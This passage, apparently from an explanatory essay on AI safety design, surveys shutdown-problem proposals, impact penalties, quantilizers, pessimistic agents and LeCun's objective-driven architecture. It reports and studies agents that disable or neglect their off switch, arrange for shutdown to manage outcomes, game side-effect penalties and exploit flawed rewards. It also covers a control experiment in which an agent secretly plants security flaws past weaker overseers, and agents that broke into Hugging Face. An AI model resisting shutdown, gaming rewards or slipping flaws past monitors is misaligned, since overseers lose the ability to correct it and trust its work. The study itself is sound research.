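The correction term $\theta$ offsets the difference, so the agent neither gains nor loses expected utility when the button is pressed. Suppose the care agent expects a utility of 0.8 from normal work and 0.3 from shutting down, and the button has an even chance of being pressed. The agent could disable the button, but doing so would lower its utility by 0.05.

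| Design | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| No correction term | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| With $\theta = 0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.75 |

With the correction, the agent doesn't interfere with the button. After a press, the agent gets a fixed bonus $\theta$ whatever it does next, so shutting down is still its best option.

The defects arise because the two expectations of $U_S$ cancel for any action, so the agent's total expected utility is $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$. The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If a wire to the button comes loose and repairing it would lower utility by 0.01, the agent compares 0.79 with 0.8 and leaves the wire loose. It also has no reason to give the button to a helper it builds if leaving the button out would save even a few resources.

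The agent also does not prepare for being shut down. Suppose one operation is worth 0.80, and the patient can safely wait if the agent stops halfway. Another is worth 0.81, but the patient dies if the agent stops halfway. The agent chooses the second, even if someone is 99 per cent likely to press the shutdown button.

Another defect comes from conditioning on the absence of a press, which lets the agent do what decision theorists call managing the news. Suppose the agent's treatment works with probability 0.8, and the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the treatment fails. Then the treatment worked in every history without a press, so $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ rises to 1, though the patient is no better off.

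Designers can remove this incentive by giving the agent compensation equal to the normal utility it expected just before the press. If the treatment has already failed, the compensation is 0, and the arrangement is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as before. The agent still has no reason to keep the button working. An indifferent agent also needs accurate estimates, because if it expects the compensation to exceed the utility it would have received without the press, it will look for ways to get the button pressed.

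### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept shutdown because a person's decision to switch it off is evidence about what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this possibility in *The Off-Switch Game*, which builds on their cooperative game in which a robot is uncertain what its human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

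Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, for an action of uncertain value $U$,

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The two are equal only if the robot already knows whether the action is worth taking. Unlike an indifferent agent, this robot would give up some utility to repair its off switch, because a working switch is worth 6 to it.

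People make mistakes, though. If the human decides wrongly with probability $e$ in either case, and the action is good with probability $p$, deferring is worth

$$10p(1 - e) - 20(1 - p)e$$

With the original $p$ of 0.6, this is 6 − 14e, so the robot defers as long as she errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
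|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The robot may be right to ignore a mistaken human if its confidence is justified, but it can also be confident and wrong. Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference is that once the agent has learned all it can from people, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop. If its designers left the right utility function out of the candidates it considers, it will become confident in a wrong one. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which errors in the robot's set of possible reward functions remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. The off-switch game assumes that the designers have made no such error, but shutdown is most needed when they have.

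The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Suppose only the robot has seen the test showing that a drug will help this patient, and the doctor still thinks the drug has a 0.4 chance of doing serious harm. If the robot asks her and she learns nothing from the question, she says no, and both lose the 10 units the drug was worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that in such cases a robot that shares a perfectly rational human's goals may still do best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

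### Thornley's incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the difficulty comes from agents' preferences about when shutdown happens. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents meeting a few ordinary-looking conditions will often make sacrifices to cause the shutdown button to be pressed or to prevent it, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. He proposes dropping completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options.

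Thornley's agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where the length is the time until shutdown. It prefers nine recovered patients to eight if it runs for two days in both cases. But it has no preference between a one-day trajectory and a two-day trajectory, however many patients recover in each, and picks between them at random.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects resistance to shutdown. An agent expects to help 5 patients if it runs for one day and 9 if it runs for two, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could raise the chance of a second day to 95 per cent by spending time blocking the shutdown button, but it would then help one fewer patient in either case.

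| Option | Patients helped if it runs one day | Patients helped if it runs two days | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Block the button | 4 | 8 | 7.8 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the button, because blocking has an expected utility of 7.8 and leaving it alone has 7. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length. Blocking gives 4 instead of 5 for one length and 8 instead of 9 for the other, so the agent leaves the button alone. Thornley later showed that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of the different lengths.

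To train agents like this, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward that penalises repetition, described in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown, which lengthens its trajectory. Its score is the value of the coins it collects divided by the maximum it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. Over a series of attempts, the score shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. The best policy is therefore to vary the length at random and collect as much coin value as possible each time. Agents trained with this reward learned to do both, while agents trained with an ordinary reward chose the same length nearly every time.

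Critics doubt that such preferences would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often gain by committing in advance to a rule that fills them. A capable agent might then end up with complete preferences, including one about shutdown. But an agent that remembers what it gave up can avoid certain losses without filling the gaps. Stable incomplete preferences are therefore possible, but this doesn't show that training will produce them in an agent that plans over years.

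Resistance with side benefits exposes another weakness. Suppose the action that blocks the button also opens a supply cupboard, so that the agent helps 4 patients in one day or 10 in two. Blocking is then worse for one length and better for the other. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it is indifferent between blocking the button and not blocking it. Designers also have to define when a trajectory ends, including whether switching off the original agent counts as shutdown if it has started a copy of itself on another computer.

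### Nayebi's ranked utilities

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi takes a different approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He keeps complete preferences but splits the utility function into five separate parts: deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and the task itself. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + w_3U_3 + w_4U_4 + w_5U_5$$

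with weights so far apart that no possible gain in the lower parts can make up for a violation in a higher one. Because the second part rewards a working switch, this agent would repair the loose wire that the indifferent agent ignores.

Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a one-round off-switch game in which the human and the agent have different information. He extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The extended result puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation even when each part is slightly wrong and the planning is slightly worse than optimal.

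How large the weights need to be depends on the smallest violation that matters. Suppose the four lower parts can together add at most 5 to the total, and the mildest refusal to defer lowers $U_1$ by 0.1. Then $w_1$ must exceed 50. With a weight of 60, an action that is sure to be a refusal lowers the total by at least 6, so the agent never chooses it. But a 1 per cent risk of the mildest refusal lowers the expected total by only 0.06, and the agent would run that risk for a gain of 0.1 from the lower parts. A larger weight reduces the risk it will accept. If designers allowed no trade-offs, the agent might spend all its time on tiny reductions in the risk and never treat anyone.

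Large weights also magnify errors. Suppose developers train the deference part on examples, and it wrongly scores a silent operator 0.05 higher than one who objects. With a weight of 60, that error makes silence worth an extra 3, more than most of what the agent could gain from its task. The agent would then have a strong reason to discourage objections. Nayebi's limit on violations covers such errors only if they are small enough, which designers would have to check.

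The guarantee also applies only as long as the agent keeps this design. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible. A procedure can decide the question over a fixed number of steps, and he describes an efficient randomised way to check it.

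## Utility functions that limit side effects or the force of optimisation

One of the five parts of Nayebi's utility function rewards low impact on the world, and this part takes priority over the task. Low impact limits the damage an agent does before its designers notice a mistake in its utility function. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot with a faulty reward function. Little is lost if the robot goes to the wrong place before its designers correct the function, but a correction can't undo the damage if the robot has already broken an expensive machine.

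Some designers accept that the utility function will be imperfect and penalise the agent for changing the world. Others limit how hard the agent optimises that function, or make it plan for the worst case.

### What counts as a change

An impact penalty subtracts a measure of change from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

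$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the robot breaks the eggs but walks around a vase instead of knocking it over, because the detour takes little extra time.

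The most obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a small grid restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. With some versions of the penalty, it took the sushi off the belt anyway. If the customer had eaten the sushi, the world could never have returned to its starting state, and the agent would have received a penalty for the difference.

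Designers can avoid this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline failed on another grid, where the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline at every later step.

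Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase is intact but would otherwise have been broken. The agent ends with 35 if the vase stays safe for 15 such steps, but with 47 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 3. A care agent that gets a single reward for saving a dying patient would have the same reason to let the patient die afterwards.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent then incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it gets the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The table gives the results for one version of the penalty, discounted relative reachability.

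| Baseline | What the agent does with the sushi | What the agent does with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it off the belt | Rescues it |
| The agent never acts | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back to break |
| The agent does nothing at this step | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing. In both, the agent stays idle afterwards.

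Designers still have to define "doing nothing". If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues say such baselines are hard to define without reference to the task. For a care agent halfway through an operation, doing nothing might be the most harmful choice. Reading information can also have side effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), an evaluation of five language models over 20,520 episodes, studies "trap reads", in which reading information can remove a change the agent needs, and the agent cannot undo this during the episode.

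### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Designers must also choose the measure of change, $d$. One option is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, less if getting there takes time, and 0 if it is impossible. The measure $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase, the agent has no reason to avoid breaking more.

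Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The formula averages the loss of reachability compared with the baseline over every state $s$ in the set of possible states $S$, counting gains as zero. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it sideways puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.2, while pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6. The agent therefore has a reason to push it sideways.

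Turner and colleagues generalise this to attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in what the agent could achieve under a set of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the total discounted reward the agent could get under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

$$R_{AUP}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

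The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, which are used only to measure change. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the goals' units.

Suppose a care agent has two auxiliary goals, a tidy ward and working equipment, and could earn 10 on each if it did nothing now. Ordinary treatment is worth 0.8 and lowers the tidiness figure to 9, for a scaled penalty of 1/20, or 0.05. Treatment using parts taken from another patient's ventilator is worth 0.9 but lowers the equipment figure to 2, for a scaled penalty of 8/20, or 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ordinary treatment scores 0.775 and taking the parts scores 0.7, so the agent chooses ordinary treatment. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.29, it would take the parts.

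Turner and colleagues argue that damage usually hinders many goals at once. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals therefore probably preserves its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not among them. In their gridworld experiments, preserving the ability to pursue as few as five randomly generated goals was enough to prevent side effects.

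Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The comparison also has to cover several steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 under that goal. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with the shutdown that would otherwise follow gives a penalty close to 250.

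Counting gains makes the agent less useful, because many changes that people want also alter what the agent can achieve. In the grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to 0, so the agent incurred the full penalty. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agents never finished the task.

The design of the grid helps explain why random goals succeed. Its states already record the positions of the crate, the vase and the human, so a random goal over those states is likely to depend on them. If a care agent's model has no variable for a patient's pain, none of its auxiliary goals can depend on pain, and the agent receives no penalty for causing it. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the task in more complicated settings. Designers would then have to choose goals that depend on whatever they don't want the agent to damage.

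### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between these two scores across overseers.

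The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm the action actually caused, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ (alpha) is the rate of harm that designers will accept, and $\eta$ (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action. The long-run rate of harm therefore settles at no more than 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove this bound without assuming anything about how situations arise, provided that the baseline action is always harmless and the overseers always score other actions differently from it.

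They tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, the most thorough patch came from an agent with secret instructions to plant a security flaw. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw, served as the baseline.

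| Accepted rate of planted flaws | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always use the baseline patch) | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm came close to their targets, but the system became much less useful. With the 5 per cent target, it solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than it did by always using the baseline patch. The loss was smaller in a text adventure game with moral choices, where a 10 per cent target roughly halved the rate of ethical violations, from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. But the baseline in the game was the option with the fewest violations, so designers had to define what counts as a violation.

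The method also needs failures to learn from, since it keeps lowering the weight until something goes wrong. Relying on failures is acceptable for flaws that people can repair afterwards, but Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Quantilizers

An agent can also be safer if it searches less hard for a high score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a way to make this precise. Designers supply a base distribution $D$, which gives each action a probability. For example, it might say how likely a doctor would be to choose each treatment plan. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities:

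$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If several actions tie at the cut-off, they share the remaining probability. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base allows.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, but a maximiser might pick the rotten one every time if whatever makes it rotten also gives it the highest score.

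The safety guarantee follows from the definition. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the utility function leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution, for any harm function, so the factor is 100 when $q = 0.01$. If one in a million of the doctor's plans would kill the patient, this quantilizer picks such a plan with probability at most one in ten thousand.

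No other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a rule chose some action $a$ with probability above $D(a)/q$, the guarantee would fail for a harm function that is zero everywhere except at $a$. The guarantee therefore caps each action's probability at $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer maximises expected utility under these caps by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1.

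The bound applies to good actions too. Suppose a person choosing at random from their usual ideas would come up with a working design for a new drug once in $10^{12}$ tries. A 0.01-quantilizer would find one at most once in $10^{10}$ tries. To find one reliably, designers would need a $q$ of about $10^{-12}$, and the bound would then allow harm to grow by a factor of $10^{12}$. I think this is the most serious limitation of quantilizers for superhuman tasks, because the guarantee is weakest when the agent has to do something people almost never do.

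The strength of the bound also depends on how safe the base is. If one in a thousand of the base's actions is catastrophic, a 0.01-quantilizer may pick a catastrophic one a tenth of the time. If one in a hundred is catastrophic, the bound allows the quantilizer to pick one every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Surgeons, for example, accept serious risks for large benefits. A quantilizer could multiply the risks without preserving any benefit that its utility function leaves out.

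Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If the agent makes three separate choices with $q = 0.01$, a particular sequence of actions can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as under the base. When the harms of separate actions add up, the total is still at most 100 times that of the base. But harm can also come from a combination of harmless actions. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program. Each trade would be ordinary, but the agent could spell out any program. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent in a way that excludes such cases. Designers could instead have the agent quantilize once over complete plans. This restores the 100-fold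 limit but keeps the agent much closer to the base at each step.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines how well quantilizing handles different errors in the utility function. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when true performance can fall far below the agent's score but can't exceed it by much. Imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee when true performance can be far above the score but only a limited amount below it. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives a guarantee.

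In early tests on three simple control tasks and games, maximisers exploited the flawed reward every time. In a pinball game, one trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it score indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation of human players on only one, controlling a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the programs only approximated a quantilizer and learned from only a sample of human play.

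### Where a trusted base comes from

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from. One natural source is a model trained to predict what people would do. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from an earlier model that only predicts text. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this measure, a 0.01-quantilizer stays within $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of its base distribution.

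Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that limiting an advanced agent's divergence from a base policy is unreliable if that policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person rather than the person's actual behaviour. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. A doctor might be certain never to give a particular drug, while a predictor that has never seen the doctor in that situation gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent rewarded for giving the drug can then do so with little divergence from the prediction. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found evidence of the problem when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning.

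Researchers at Google DeepMind also doubt that a general limit on optimisation is worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that such a limit would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of the agent's planning, including the useful part. The paper describes more promising results from training the agent only on short-term outcomes and using an overseer's approval to account for longer-term ones. Designers then need an overseer who can judge long-term consequences well.

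### Pessimistic agents

A quantilizer with a poor base can still choose something that nobody has ever done. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids unprecedented events, including ones its designers never thought of. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy

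$$\pi = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi'}\, \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi'}_\nu(h)$$

For each policy $\pi'$, the agent finds the lowest value that any model $\nu$ in the set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ assigns to that policy after the history $h$, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a standard treatment worth 0.8 and a drug that cures according to one model (probability 0.6) and kills according to another (probability 0.4). With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent considers only the first model and gives the drug. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both models, values the drug at 0 and gives the standard treatment.

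Because such an agent avoids exploring, it has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

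Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to 0. The agent can do better than the mentor by choosing among the actions the mentor takes. If the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

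$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the second keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the first one's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model is always in the agent's set. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or calls the mentor.

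Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses a similar hypothesis, that any departure from a routine brings zero reward forever, to make an agent behave badly. Here the hypothesis protects people, and designers don't have to describe the events they fear. For example, a pessimistic enough agent would probably not hold a sheet of paper in front of its reward camera if nobody had done so before.

The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, however, so an agent cautious enough to avoid causing an unprecedented disaster may well also avoid producing the first cure for a disease unless the mentor acts first. The required caution can also be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, 99 per cent confidence that the agent won't cause $E$ requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Having the mentor take every action at first can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes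 over. But designers don't know $w(\mu)$ or $c_E$, and $c_E$ tends to be smaller for complicated events. The agent can also be run only with very simple sets of models, and the proofs don't limit how long it takes to match the mentor.

More recent work obtains stronger results in narrower settings. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks its mentor. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, so a 99.9 per cent chance per step leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The goal is to keep this overall chance close to the mentor's, which may not be enough if the mentor is careless.

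*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. An agent that acts in the first round regardless of what it sees can suffer an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help. Otherwise, cautious learning can work, but Plaut's upper bound on the agent's losses grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so the bound is most meaningful when there are few features.

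## Current proposals that keep the objective separate from the world model

Quantilizers and pessimistic agents are still mostly theory, but several prominent researchers want to build working systems with the same two components. One predicts what will happen, and the other determines which outcomes are acceptable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, leads one of the best-funded attempts. He spent 12 years running AI research at Meta, then left to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs.

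### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), describes its main parts:

- Perception estimates the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow an imagined sequence of actions.
- The task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal.
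- Guardrail objectives, which are fixed, add a cost for unsafe states.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

With $W$ for the world model and $s_t$ for the predicted state at step $t$, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_T}\; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_t = W(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so this design closely resembles Hibbard's model-based utility function. The task cost applies to the final state, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. LeCun points out that the procedure is identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method. If the outcome is uncertain, the actor can plan for the average or worst case.

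LeCun's preferred kind of world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts observations into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation rather than every pixel of a future image. The representation leaves out details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. The costs are computed from it, so if training leaves out a patient's pain because it is hard to predict from video, no guardrail can assign a cost to that pain.

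LeCun says such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He contrasts them with language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has probability $e$ of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1 - e)^n$. At $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37 per cent of the time. But the formula applies only if the error rate stays constant and a model can never recover from a mistake. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun grants that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be nearly impossible if small errors built up in this way.

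A better argument for his design, which doesn't need the formula, is that the actor can reject a plan before doing anything because the world model has already predicted where the plan leads. This works only if the guardrails outweigh the task. As with an impact penalty, the agent will accept a guardrail penalty whenever the gain on the task is larger. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns about this kind of trade-off when safety requirements are penalties in a reward function.

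Designers could instead make the guardrails hard limits that no gain on the task can offset. Safety would then depend on how accurate the predictions are and where designers set the limits. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* adds that a model can predict plausible observations and still be too imprecise for safe decisions.

Researchers have tried predictive guardrails on agents built from language models. In *SafePred* (2026), a second language model acts as the world model and predicts the risks of what a computer-using agent is about to do. This made the agent safer, but how well it worked depended on the quality of the guardrail's reasoning and of the safety policy it was given. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments,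 and the strongest guard could reduce task completion and be substantially more expensive to run. LeCun thinks language models make poor world models, so these results are stronger evidence against relying on prediction alone than against his design.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's statements in 2026

AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", for use in industrial process control, robotics, healthcare and similar fields. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion and reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current models are brittle. According to EDB Singapore's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, LeCun said the company's technology would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models, and that its prototypes already had some common sense.

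LeCun presented the same architecture, with guardrail objectives in the same place, in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University in April. The results he showed were about understanding images and video and planning robot movements. They support his claim that such world models can be learned, but they don't test whether the guardrails make an agent safe.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says "we will still be their boss", comparing future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist directing them.

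In October LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents did not worry him either. In one of them, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incident. But if the agents did exactly what they were asked and still broke into another company, their instructions left out something important. An objective-driven agent would have the same problem if its guardrails were incomplete.

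### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's 2022 paper never explains how to write the most important part of its design, the intrinsic cost. This hard-wired module measures the agent's "discomfort", and a trainable module called the critic learns to predict it. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might include pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby. He gives no code for it and no detailed argument that these would produce a kind or controllable agent.

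Some of the suggested drives would make an agent harder to control. A robot whose "hunger" is a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the agent may not learn well without curiosity. Even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

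The social drives are harder to write. Byrnes guesses that designers might show people frames of video from the robot's cameras and ask them to rate each one from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human praising me right now?" They would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total, and then freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. But if the agent strapped people to beds and gave them endless heroin, and in their delirium they thanked it for keeping the drip on, the frames would show company, joy and praise without pain. The network might then give those frames its best possible score.

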